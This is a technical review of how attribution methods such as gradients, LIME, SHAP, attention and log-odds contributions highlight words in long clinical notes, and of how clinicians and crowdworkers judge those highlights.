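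The convolutional network in *Deep EHR* has filters that span one, two and three words. If there are 256 of each, they can pool up to 256 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 1,536 word positions, more than the number of words in an average record. The actual number is lower because filters often pick the same phrases and some output zero, but a large part of the record can still have a non-zero gradient. The log-odds contributions come from the same positions, so in principle they are no sparser. They look sparser because phrases like "left ankle", which barely activate their filters, contribute almost nothing.

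The random error in LIME and SHAP scores comes from the methods themselves, which estimate scores from a random sample of altered texts. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) found that the ranking of words became less stable as texts got longer, with a marked drop already at 20 tokens. The paper's explanation is that a single word or short phrase can decide the label, and a random sample may contain few altered texts that keep that phrase intact. The chance of missing important phrases grows with the number of phrases.

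### Copied text and near-ties

Doctors often copy text from one note into the next. If an identically worded passage containing "atrial fibrillation" appears in four notes, a convolutional filter has the same activation at all four places. The software's tie-breaking rule then determines which copy gets the credit. A network that averages over words would give each copy a quarter of the credit.

The gradient method of Liu and colleagues makes the problem worse by dividing by word count, which gives a fainter colour to a diagnosis that many doctors wrote about.

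When two phrases activate a filter almost equally, a small edit can move the highlight from one to the other. Suppose the toy network's arrhythmia filter has an activation of 2.00 at a mention in March and 1.99 at a mention in July. If someone rewords the March note and its activation drops to 1.98, the whole contribution moves to July. The log-odds change by only 0.009, but the red phrase is now in a different note. The gradients move too, because they also depend on which phrase has the highest activation. These near-ties are more common in long records, which have more phrases that could activate each filter.

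### Distance, splitting and truncation

An LSTM that reads a record from start to finish must carry information from the first note through thousands of steps, and the gradient must pass back through the same steps. If each step preserved 99% of the gradient, 37% would reach a word 100 steps from the end, and 0.004% would reach a word 1,000 steps from it. Highlights would then cluster near the end of the record. These highlights can be faithful to the model, because a network that has lost the early notes doesn't use them. But a doctor could take the lack of highlights on early pages to mean that nothing there was medically important.

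Liu and colleagues had this problem during training. They first tried making the LSTM predict the disease at every word, which did not help. They then pooled over all the LSTM's internal states or split the record by visit, both of which shorten the path from each word to the output.

Results from Jain and colleagues suggest how much performance an LSTM can lose on long text. The inputs for their five tasks averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. In predicting readmission to intensive care within 30 days, a two-way LSTM without attention had an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with 0.70 for logistic regression on word counts. Adding an attention layer, which connects every position directly to the output, raised the LSTM to 0.71. The other four tasks showed the same pattern.

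They also compared the attention weights with gradient scores for the same words, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For the LSTM, tau ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 across the tasks, which means the two scores ranked roughly 62% to 75% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, tau ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. Agreement is probably lower for the LSTM because its state at each position also reflects other words, so the attention weight at a position and the gradient of the word there measure different things.

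All of these correlations were statistically significant, but significance means little on long texts, because with 3,900 words even a tau of about 0.02 would pass the usual threshold.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights at test time with weights based on a separate logistic regression. Each word's weight depended on the size of its coefficient, which is the amount the word adds to that regression's log-odds. The area under the curve fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.83 to 0.80 for death within a year, and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery. The fixed weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, yet one patient's prediction only went from 0.798 to 0.800. A network could therefore use attention weights with a known meaning and lose only a modest amount of accuracy. However, these weights would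 ignore context and would not show whether a word raised or lowered the risk.

*Explainable Prediction of Adverse Outcomes Using Clinical Notes* (2019) objects that Jain and colleagues never examined the quality of the explanations, which would require human analysis. Its own qualitative analysis found attention clinically informative. That is evidence of plausibility, but Jain and colleagues tested faithfulness, so both findings can be true.

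BERT-style transformers usually accept at most 512 tokens, so developers split longer records into chunks. *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data* (2022) shows attention maps for one intensive-care patient whose nursing notes filled at least 33 chunks. One chunk describes the patient's posture and responses after a brain haemorrhage, while another reports a draining urinary catheter and no neurological change. Attention weights sum to one within each chunk, so words in a routine chunk can be shaded as darkly as words in the chunk that drove the prediction. Gradients avoid this problem if the model combines the chunks into a single output, because every word is then scored against that output.

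Other developers cut off the end of the text. The missing words can't affect the prediction, and on the screen they look the same as words that the model processed but that didn't affect the prediction either. The loss can be serious if important evidence comes late. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) looked at where two teams of professional coders had marked the evidence for diagnosis codes. The team that marked just enough to justify each code put most of its marks near the beginning and end of the documents.

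### How many highlighted words are right

The best measurements on long notes come from medical coding, because experts can mark the words that justify a code. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer that takes up to 6,000 tokens at once to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They tested the highlights against professional coders' marks on 61 summaries, which had about 14 codes each.

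The table shows results for their standard model, averaged over ten training runs. Precision is the percentage of highlighted tokens that the experts also marked. F1 combines precision with recall, the percentage of expert-marked tokens that the method highlighted. The last column shows the percentage of codes for which no token scored high enough to be highlighted.

| Score | Precision | F1 | Standard deviation of F1 between runs | No highlight |
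|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 64.7 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 31.0 | 31.6 | 1.2 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 31.3 | 31.9 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Attention | 35.9 | 36.6 | 5.3 | 21.1 |
| AttInGrad | 40.7 | 41.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

AttInGrad is the method that Edin and colleagues proposed. It multiplies a token's attention weight by the norm of its gradient-times-input products:

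AttInGrad = attention weight × ‖g ⊙ e‖

where ⊙ means multiplying the gradient and the embedding number by number. They had noticed that attention and gradients rarely made the same mistakes. A comma with a high attention weight but a tiny gradient score gets a low product, and so does a word with a large gradient that the attention layer ignores.

These figures contradict the strong version of the 2018 claim that gradients cannot produce meaningful interpretations. Even unsigned gradient scores matched the experts' marks far better than chance on long hospital documents. But about two-thirds of the tokens they highlighted were outside those marks, and even for AttInGrad 59% were.

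Some of those tokens are not really errors. If a summary mentions hypertension several times, the coders may have marked only the first mention. Beckh and colleagues found a model that highlighted "hypertension" in four places. They also found that in about half of the cases where the highlights and the marks shared no token, the highlighted words meant the same as the marked ones. They judged this themselves, with basic medical knowledge, and called for expert assessment.

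The experts' marks are an imperfect standard too. A second team of coders had marked all the evidence in some of the same notes, so the first team's marks should have been a subset of theirs. Beckh and colleagues compared 331 codes that both teams had assigned and found that this was true for only 55.

The tests on expert marks also leave out false alarms, which would make up most of what a doctor reads in *Deep EHR*. Experts don't mark evidence for a diagnosis the patient doesn't have, and Beckh and colleagues note that this makes false positives hard to evaluate. AttInGrad may do worse on false alarms, as it did on codes the model missed, where its F1 was 35.7, compared with 43.9 for codes the model predicted correctly.

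Forecasting is probably harder to explain than coding. A phrase in the summary usually justifies a code for endocarditis, but a forecast of heart failure may combine hundreds of weak signs that no expert would mark.

Beckh and colleagues found that the models were more likely to miss a code when they highlighted fewer words for it. Sparse highlights are therefore not a sign of a better prediction, though they may look more convincing. This calls for caution about *Deep EHR*, where the convolutional network's highlights were sparser than those from the visit-based one.

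Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, tested LIME on a forecast-like task. They took 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones and trained a transformer to tell whether each hospital stay had been longer than the median. For 20 summaries, they deleted LIME's ten highest-scoring tokens one at a time. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after three or four. Deleting random tokens had a weaker, more gradual effect. LIME therefore found words that affected the prediction, but a display highlighting its top ten would include several that had little effect.

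The most frequent of the 200 tokens in these lists included underscores, numbers, "and", "Your" and "no". Miok and colleagues treat them all as uninformative, which is fair for underscores. But "no" can reverse the meaning of a finding, so a filter that hides it could leave a symptom highlighted without the word that denies it. Liu and colleagues removed stop words before training, so their displays could not show such words whichever score they used.

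Miok and colleagues also wrote a short artificial note and had LIME make 500 copies with random words masked. The model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of the copies (17.2%), including some that were barely readable. The researchers conclude that LIME relies on unrealistic inputs. They don't report the prediction for the intact note, which makes the result harder to interpret. A probability of 0.78 for a masked copy, for example, could be a large fall from the original prediction or no change.

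The paper also lists instability between runs as a fault of LIME, but no runs were repeated to measure it. There is good reason to expect instability on long notes, because LIME fits one weight per word. 500 copies are ample for a note of 40 words, but for a summary with 800 different words they leave many sets of weights that fit equally well. LIME's settings and the random sample then determine which set it returns.

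### Remedies with measured support

Edin and colleagues tried several ways to improve the highlights. Three of them changed the training of the model without using any expert marks:

- Input gradient regularization adds a penalty for large gradients, so that the model becomes less sensitive to small changes in the input.
- Projected gradient descent adds noise to the embeddings, chosen to cause as much error as possible, and trains the model to predict correctly anyway.
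- Token masking hides about 90% of the input and trains the model to give nearly the same output from what remains.

A fourth approach trained the attention weights to match the experts' marks. The table shows the effect of each change on F1:

| Change | Score used for the highlights | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the gradient score (AttInGrad) | Attention | 36.6 | 41.5 |
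| Set punctuation and similar tokens to zero | Attention | 36.5 | 40.2 |
| Set punctuation and similar tokens to zero | Gradient times input, norm | 31.6 | 31.7 |
| Input gradient regularization | Gradient times input, norm | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Token masking | Gradient times input, norm | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Projected gradient descent | Gradient times input, norm | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| Train on expert marks | Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 |
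| Train on expert marks | Gradient times input, norm | 31.6 | 32.0 |

Correcting attention produced the largest gains. Punctuation and fragments without letters or digits made up 32.2% of all tokens but only 5.8% of the tokens the experts marked, and attention often scored them highly. Edin and colleagues suspect that the transformer stores information about the surrounding text at these positions, and that the position it uses varies between training runs. This would explain why attention varied most between runs. Removing these tokens reduced the standard deviation from 5.4 to 3.9.

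Training on expert marks helped attention much more than it helped gradients. If the model had learned to rely on better evidence, both should have improved. Edin and colleagues therefore think the extra training mainly repaired the attention weights.

The changes to training had small effects. Input gradient regularization raised F1 for gradient times input by 1.4 points and reduced its standard deviation between runs from 1.2 to 0.7, without making the model less accurate at coding. On a larger set of 242 summaries, the gain was 1.2 points. Training took about 36 hours instead of 8. A hospital could reasonably try the regularization, but a noisy display would still be noisy.

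AttInGrad also did well when Edin and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking. It had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.86 against 0.82 for attention and 0.75 for gradient times input, though gradient times input had slightly better sufficiency. But combining attention with gradients does not always help. Edin and colleagues also tried multiplying the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, which gave an F1 of 34.8, lower than attention alone. Fan and colleagues had more success with a related method on structured hospital records, and found that adding attention layers to recurrent networks did not reduce accuracy.

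For near-ties, a smoother network may help. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) replaced relu with a smooth version and max pooling with a function called log-sum-exp. The explanations became more robust and had better infidelity scores. Log-sum-exp combines all the activations of a filter:

pooled value = (1/r) × ln(e^(r·a₁) + e^(r·a₂) + … + e^(r·aₙ))

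where a₁ to aₙ are the activations at each position and r sets how closely the function follows the maximum. Each position gets a share of the gradient in proportion to e^(r·a), so credit moves gradually from one mention to another instead of jumping.

The choice of r matters on a long record. Suppose two mentions of an arrhythmia have activations of 2.0 and 1.6, and the other 1,298 positions have an activation of 0. With r = 1, the two mentions together get less than 1% of the gradient because the other positions collectively outweigh them. With r = 5, the stronger mention gets 84%, the weaker one 11% and all the rest 5%. A developer who copied the smooth version from a network for short texts could make the noise worse.

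SmoothGrad is the best-known remedy for noisy gradients, but Edin and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, and the main evidence for it comes from work on images.

### Log-odds and deletion scores on long notes

Log-odds contributions avoid some of these faults. They need no random sampling, they have signs, and a phrase that barely activates its filter stays faint however long the record is. They have the same problems with copied text and near-ties, because they are also assigned to the winning phrase. Many faint contributions can also still add up to a large total.

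The isolated-phrase score is steadier still. It depends only on the phrase and the network, so if the software always puts the phrase in the same position and leaves out laboratory values and demographics, "atrial fibrillation" gets the same score in every patient's record, however long the record is and however many times the phrase appears. This consistency is probably one reason the highlights from the visit-based network looked intuitive. But it also means that the rest of the patient's notes affect only whether the network selects the phrase, not how dark its highlight is.

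Deleting one token at a time did no better than gradients on discharge summaries. Edin and colleagues compared the methods on a single trained model. Deletion had an F1 of 32.9, gradient times input 31.3, and integrated gradients 34.4. LIME had 36.1, KernelSHAP (a common version of SHAP) 21.5, and AttInGrad 39.9. Differences of a few points could easily change with another training run. Time is a bigger obstacle for LIME and KernelSHAP, which took around 45 minutes per summary on a powerful graphics processor.

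Deleting a word can also add noise to its score when a model reads a record in chunks. The deletion shifts all the later text by one position, which moves a word across every later chunk boundary, and the score includes the effects of those shifts. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the boundaries in place.

As with gradients, redundant evidence lowers a deletion score less in log-odds than in probability. Suppose either of two warning signs alone gives a probability of 0.99, and both together give 0.9999. Removing one lowers the probability by only 0.01 but the log-odds by 4.6. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested this on language models that return a probability for each of a set of options. When either of two planted triggers was enough, KernelSHAP recovered the relationship between them 89–100% of the time with log-odds and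 57–82% with probabilities. Switching to log-odds required no extra runs of the model.

The log-odds scale helps only if the effect levels off in the final step from log-odds to probability. It does not restore a mention that max pooling has already discarded. Delaunay also worked with short inputs, including artificial descriptions of emergency patients, and used 512 altered copies of each, which is fewer than half the number of words in an average *Deep EHR* record.

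## Turning word scores into highlights on the page

The software takes several more steps to turn a score, such as +1.26 for "fibrillation", into a red word on the doctor's screen. It joins fragments into words and words into phrases, handles negated and repeated findings, picks colours and shades, and selects which words to leave plain. Each step can change what the doctor notices, even though the model and its scores stay the same.

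### From word pieces to phrases

BERT-style transformers split uncommon words into pieces. In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted deaths among intensive-care patients and used integrated gradients to score the words in the patients' admission notes. They give the example of "extubated" (taken off a breathing tube), which the model receives as "ex ##tub ##ated". Each piece has its own score, so a screen could show only "tub" in red, which would make no sense to a doctor.

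Suppose a word's three pieces score +0.6, −0.1 and +0.4. The word's score is +0.9 if the software adds them, +0.3 if it averages them and +0.6 if it keeps the largest. Only adding leaves the note's total unchanged, as completeness requires. Averaging tends to make words with many pieces fainter, which in clinical notes are often drug names and diagnoses. But with gradient norms, adding can give a word a high score just because it has many pieces.

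The same choice comes up when the software joins words into phrases. In the toy note, "atrial" (+0.54) and "fibrillation" (+1.26) add up to a phrase score of +1.8. One coloured phrase is easier to read than two words in different shades, but the total can hide word scores that cancel out. If "denied" scores −0.8 in "denied chest pain", while "chest" scores +0.3 and "pain" +0.5, the phrase scores zero and looks the same as a phrase whose words all score zero.

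The software also needs rules for where a phrase begins and ends. *Curation of a Cardiology Interface Terminology for Highlighting Electronic Health Records* (Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives such rules for a system that highlights medical details so that doctors can skim a note. The system highlights terms from a list and does not explain any prediction. A joining rule combines neighbouring terms, so "high" and "TSH" (a thyroid test) become "high TSH". An extension rule adds a plain word next to a term, so "sigmoidoscopy" becomes "flexible sigmoidoscopy". The system rejects phrases that end in an adjective, such as "several large", because they are incomplete. A display of attribution scores could borrow the joining rule, but the extension rule would colour words that had little or no effect on the prediction.

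### Negated and repeated findings

Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues also highlight negation words, so that a hurried doctor doesn't read "No diarrhea" as a symptom the patient has. This is harder to justify in a map of attribution scores, because "no" may have had no effect on the model, and colouring it would suggest the model took the denial into account. An underline would keep the phrase readable without suggesting this.

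Gao and colleagues noticed that negation can reverse the meaning of "fall", one of their 20 highest-scoring clinical tokens. They plan to use NegEx, an algorithm that finds negated terms. The software could use NegEx's results to label a word as negated, but it shouldn't change the word's colour. If the model treats "no falls" as a fall, the word should stay red, because changing it to blue would hide the model's mistake.

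Repeated findings also force a choice. When the toy note mentions the arrhythmia twice, the contributions are +1.8 and 0. The software could:

- colour each mention by its own score, which is faithful to the max pooling but leaves the second mention white
- colour both mentions by the higher score, which helps the doctor find every note that documents the arrhythmia but makes +1.8 look like +3.6
- give each mention the average of +0.9, which keeps the total right but makes the finding fainter each time someone copies it into another note

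Another option is to colour only the mention that the network used and link it to the other one.

### One colour or two

*VetTag* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2019) trains a transformer to assign diagnosis codes to veterinary notes and highlights the words that influenced it in a single colour, red. The paper describes the red words as contributing positively to the predicted diagnosis. However, the score is the gradient of the predicted probability, and if the software reduced it to its norm, which is never negative, words that count against the diagnosis would be red too.

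Even with signed scores, showing only the positive ones leaves out part of the explanation. The red words in the toy note add 3.0 to the bias of −3.5, which would give a risk of 38%. The actual risk is 23% because "regular exercise" subtracts 0.7, but a doctor can't see this from the red words alone.

In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) highlighted words for a model that identifies the underlying cause of death from the conditions on a death certificate. They used green for words that count toward the predicted cause and red for words that count against it. In *Deep EHR*, red words raise the estimated risk, so a doctor who used both systems could easily misread one of them. Red and green are also hard to tell apart for people with red-green colour blindness.

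Highlighting words in two colours can reveal problems that a single colour would hide. In one error that Popescu and colleagues present, the true cause of death had a positive score, while the condition the model chose had only a slightly positive score. A doctor might correctly take this as a sign that the prediction was wrong, but inaccurate scores could also produce the same pattern.

### Shades within a note and across patients

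The simplest way to set the shades is to divide every score by the highest one in the note. The top-scoring word or phrase in every note then gets the darkest shade, even if its score is close to zero. For example, "left ankle" at +0.09 in one patient's note will be as dark as "atrial fibrillation" at +1.8 in another's, if each has the highest score in its note.

Dividing every patient's scores by the same number makes the shades comparable across patients. On a scale that ends at 1.8, "left ankle" gets 5% of the full colour and looks almost white. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) scaled SHAP values this way for an experiment on how people read highlights, dividing them all by 0.405, the largest value in the data. However, one extreme score makes everything else pale. If a single phrase somewhere in the hospital's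 records contributes +9, "atrial fibrillation" drops to 20% of the full colour. Capping the scale at +2 prevents this, but then +2 and +9 look the same.

Log-odds contributions work well with a fixed scale because a given contribution always multiplies the odds by the same factor, whereas a gradient norm can't be converted into such a factor. A legend for log-odds contributions could label one shade "doubles the odds" (+0.69) and a darker one "multiplies the odds by four" (+1.39).

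Putting scores on a common scale doesn't help if they refer to different outputs. Gao and colleagues split each patient's notes into chunks and used the highest predicted risk among the chunks as the final risk. Scoring each chunk against its own prediction would darken words in chunks that had no effect on the final risk, which is the same problem attention weights have.

### How many words to colour

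Zhang and colleagues counted a word as salient if it scored at least 0.2. They chose this cut-off because it selected 11 words per note on average, about 3% of a note in their training data. They therefore based the cut-off on how much text to colour rather than on how much the words affect the prediction.

The cut-off is also harder to pass when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, because the gradient of the probability shrinks there. A word needs a log-odds gradient of at least 0.8 to pass at a predicted probability of 50%, and about 20 at 99%.

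Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues highlighted far more of each note. They measured the result in four ways:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Highlighted words ÷ all words | 74% |
| Breadth | Highlighted words ÷ highlighted terms | 1.68 |
| Completeness | Relevant details highlighted ÷ all relevant details | 98% |
| Conciseness | Relevant details highlighted ÷ all details highlighted | 84% |

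The coverage and breadth figures come from 500 discharge notes, and the other two from 20 notes that the researchers checked by hand. To find out how much highlighting is reasonable, they asked an internist to highlight 15 notes. He marked 52% to 82% of the words, with an average of 68%.

The gap between 3% and 68% arises because the internist marked everything a doctor should read, while *VetTag* marks the words behind a predicted diagnosis. A doctor who read only the words in an attribution map would miss most of what a colleague considers important.

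Completeness and conciseness are recall and precision measured against a person's view of what is relevant, so they measure plausibility. A developer could adapt them to measure faithfulness by replacing "relevant details" with phrases whose deletion changes the log-odds by more than a set amount.

### The toy note on the screen

Suppose the toy patient's note reads "Atrial fibrillation, on furosemide. Takes regular exercise." The table shows how dark each word would be as a percentage of the darkest word in the note:

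| Word | Gradient norm | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "atrial" | 43% | 43%, red |
| "fibrillation" | 86% | 100%, red |
| "furosemide" | 91% | 95%, red |
| "regular" | 100% | 22%, blue |
| "exercise" | 93% | 33%, blue |

If the software keeps only the top two, the doctor sees one of these versions, with the coloured words in bold:

| Rule | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Top two words by gradient norm | Atrial fibrillation, on furosemide. Takes **regular exercise**. |
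| Top two words by signed contribution | Atrial **fibrillation**, on **furosemide**. Takes regular exercise. |
| Top two phrases by signed contribution | **Atrial fibrillation**, on **furosemide**. Takes regular exercise. |

The cut-off makes the gradient norm more misleading. Before the cut-off was applied, four of the five words had similar shades, and "furosemide" missed the top two by only 0.02.

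The signed contributions pick out the right findings, but the cut-off separates "fibrillation" from "atrial". A doctor skimming the page could think of ventricular fibrillation, which causes cardiac arrest. Joining the words before applying the cut-off solves this. None of the three versions shows that exercise lowered the estimate, so a better rule would keep the strongest positive and negative phrases.

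### Removing words that look like noise

Developers often filter out words like "with" and "this" because they look out of place when highlighted in red. To make their results easier to read, Gao and colleagues removed numbers, separators and tokens of one or two characters. They also set aside "in", "to" and "with" because these words have little to do with a patient's prognosis. In notes about heart failure, however, removing numbers can hide the ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat), and removing two-character tokens can hide "no", "AF" and "MI" (myocardial infarction, a heart attack).

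Filtering words out of a highlight map makes it look cleaner but no more faithful to the model. Suppose a classifier has a bias of −3.0 and relies on "with", perhaps because one ward's template uses the word a lot. In one note, "with" contributes +1.5, "oedema" +0.3 and "breathless" +0.2, so the predicted risk is 27%. If the software hides "with" and rescales the shades, "oedema" becomes the darkest word and the map looks like sound medical reasoning. But deleting both visible words from the note lowers the risk only to 18%, while deleting "with" alone lowers it to 8%. The filter has hidden the word that makes up three-quarters of the total contribution, along with the only sign that something is wrong with the model.

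*VetTag* shows how filtering words can affect a paper's evidence. Zhang and colleagues list the top words for each of ten diagnoses and conclude that the words agree with medical knowledge. But they included only words from a medical dictionary, so the lists would look medical even if the model also relied on many other words. They do report that most of the salient words were in the dictionary. The filter also excludes useful terms. Zhang and colleagues praise the model for picking up "kcs", an abbreviation for an eye disease, which the dictionary software missed. The filter also lets through odd words, including "due", "this" and "time". The list for poisoning contains "maya", which may be an animal's name. Developers should want to see such words, because a model that has learned the names of individual patients may do worse on new ones.

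To stop a model from relying on "with", a developer has to remove the word before training, as Liu and colleagues did with stop words. If the developer only hides such words from the display, the screen should at least show their total contribution, such as "other words: +1.5". This is easy with log-odds contributions because they can be added together.

### How readers misjudge the colours

Readers can misjudge a highlight even when the software displays it correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences with words in random shades of red. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shade had the largest effect on the ratings, as it should, but other factors also affected them.

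One of these was word length. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind longer words. Word length also affected ratings in a German version and in a third study that used integrated gradients instead of random scores.

The crowdworkers also compared shades with one another instead of judging each on its own. This weakens the case for a fixed scale across patients, since a doctor may still treat the darkest word in a pale note as important. Some crowdworkers let their own opinions override the colour. One rated a red full stop 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Readers like this would overlook the highlight if a model did rely on punctuation.

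Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Replacing the colours with small bar charts removed the effect of word length. However, in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts found bars less helpful than coloured backgrounds. Adjusting the shades in advance to offset readers' expected errors stopped ratings from drifting over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither remedy stopped people from comparing shades.

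Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 crowdworkers and sentences from Wikipedia. Word length and capital letters again affected the ratings, with both random scores and SHAP values. The colours of neighbouring words also affected them. With random scores, a darker word on the left could make a word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, like "New York", and less important if they were unrelated. With SHAP values, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right. Giving a whole phrase one shade would remove the colour differences between its words.

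Both studies tested lay readers on single sentences, so the effects on doctors reading long notes could be larger or smaller. These biases have many chances to arise in clinical notes, because the same finding can appear as "AF" in one note and "atrial fibrillation" in another. The abbreviation has a much smaller coloured area, which could make it seem less important, but its capital letters could make it seem more important.

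## Testing the highlights with clinicians

The crowdworkers in the colour experiments could say how important a red word looked, but not whether highlighting it made medical sense. Clinicians can judge both, yet Liu and colleagues called their log-odds highlights intuitive without reporting any ratings from clinicians. Other researchers have asked clinicians whether highlighted phrases are relevant and which kind of explanation they prefer, but few have measured whether highlights improve decisions.

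### Are the phrases relevant?

In *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (2018), Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise ten conditions, such as advanced heart disease and alcohol abuse, in 1,610 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The networks have the same design as the toy classifier. For each condition, the researchers took the five phrases with the highest gradient scores across all the notes. They also took the five most important inputs to a model that used medical concepts, extracted from the notes by a program called cTAKES, instead of words.

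Clinicians rated the 50 phrases and 50 concepts from 0 (unrelated to the condition) to 3 (a direct indicator or very relevant), without knowing where each came from. The phrases averaged 2.44 and the concepts 1.9. The 300 ratings covered only 100 items, so they are not fully independent. The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it is nearly three standard errors even if each item counts only once.

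Part of the gap probably comes from the wording. The concept list for advanced heart disease includes "Heart", "Chest" and "Magnesium", while the phrase list includes "cardiomyopathy, EF 15" (EF is the ejection fraction). The clinicians found the concepts generic and the phrases specific. Any method that shows the doctor's own words would have this advantage over dictionary terms, whether or not it used gradients.

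The score itself has some of the faults of the gradient norm. Gehrmann and colleagues differentiated the loss with respect to a filter's activation instead of a word's embedding:

phrase saliency = |∂L/∂c|

where c is the filter's activation at the phrase and L is the loss for the positive label. In a network with a linear output layer, this equals (1 − p) × |w| for the phrase that the filter pools, where w is the filter's output weight, and zero for all other phrases. The result contains neither the phrase's activation nor the weight's sign.

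The factor 1 − p is largest in notes where the network gives the condition a low probability, so a search across all notes favours phrases from those notes. This may be how "respiratory viral infection by DFA" (a laboratory test) got onto the list for advanced heart disease. Most of the listed phrases are clearly relevant, though, such as "severe global left ventricular hypokinesis", which means the heart's main pumping chamber barely moves.

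Clinicians therefore found most of the phrases relevant, even though the score measures sensitivity. This is further evidence against the strong version of the 2018 judgement. But picking the five best phrases from 1,610 notes is much easier than highlighting one patient's record, where lower-ranked phrases are highlighted too. The weaker complaint, that gradient highlights look noisy on a page, has not been tested.

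The clinicians also saw each phrase without the note around it, so "heart failure" would get a 3 even if the note said that the patient's mother had it. In their comments, raters found a longer phrase that listed depression among other diseases more helpful than "depression" alone, because it showed that the words came from a list of diagnoses.

The highlighted phrases can also be relevant even when the model uses them badly. The raters had labelled the notes themselves, and a history of congestive heart failure or bypass surgery was not enough to meet the definition of advanced heart disease they used. Phrases containing "CHF" and "coronary artery bypass graft" still ranked high. A cardiologist would reasonably call them relevant, but a model that relies on them may flag patients who do not meet the definition.

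Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, had a physician compare four methods on the same notes. Their models assign diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries. For each of 100 predicted codes, the physician saw the best four-word phrase from each method, with five words of context on either side. He didn't know which method had produced which snippet. He marked every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could mark especially good ones as highly informative:

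| Method | How it picks the phrase | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | Highest attention weight for the code | 46 | 22 |
| Code description | Most similar to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | Largest sum of word coefficients | 41 | 18 |
| Max-pooling network | Largest sum of output weights | 36 | 13 |

The physician most often rated snippets from the code-description method as informative, though this method doesn't use a model. It would show the same phrase even if the classifier had assigned the code because of a ward's template text. The physician's preference for these snippets supports Jacovi and Goldberg's case against judging faithfulness by eye. The method did have an advantage, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where nothing in the note matched the description, which made up about 12% of the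 note-code pairs in the test set.

The other three methods each explain a different model, so their counts also depend on how good the models are. The attention network scored an F1 of 0.54 at assigning codes, against 0.42 for the max-pooling network and 0.27 for logistic regression. A poor snippet from the max-pooling network may correctly show that the network relied on poor evidence. For an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, its snippet was about a catheter and blood tests, though it also mentioned an angiogram.

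The differences could also be due to chance. The physician judged all four methods on the same codes, so the ten-code gap between attention and max pooling would be statistically significant only if his verdicts on the two methods differed for 26 codes or fewer. The published totals don't show how many differed.

None of the four scores settles the comparison between log-odds and gradients. For the max-pooling network, Mullenbach and colleagues added up the output weights of all the filters that pooled a phrase, without multiplying them by the activations. In the toy classifier, "atrial fibrillation" and "left ankle" would both get 0.9. This sum is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the activations, so it measures sensitivity, but it keeps the sign. The logistic regression score is closest to a log-odds contribution, and it did slightly better than the max-pooling score, but on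 a weaker model.

Relevance figures also depend on whether researchers count sentences or cases. In *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020) had a physician judge sentences selected by a model's attention weights. The model predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and death in intensive care. For patients who developed sepsis, the physician found 41.8% of the sentences helpful, but found the explanation helpful in 96.4% of cases. Each explanation had about 16 sentences, so it could count as helpful even if most of them were not. The percentage of helpful sentences would matter more to a doctor who has to read all 16.

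### Which explanation do clinicians prefer?

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, of whom 78% were nurses and 9% were doctors. A transformer predicted from admission notes whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- LIME highlights, in one colour for words that pointed to death and another for words that pointed to survival
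- attention highlights, in a single colour on the top 30% of words
- the three most similar past patients with the same outcome as the prediction
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by the language model GPT-4

Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Several disliked seeing words like "of" and "with" highlighted. Fourteen said LIME's highlights matched their own thinking, and one approved of the colour on "intubated" and "unresponsive".

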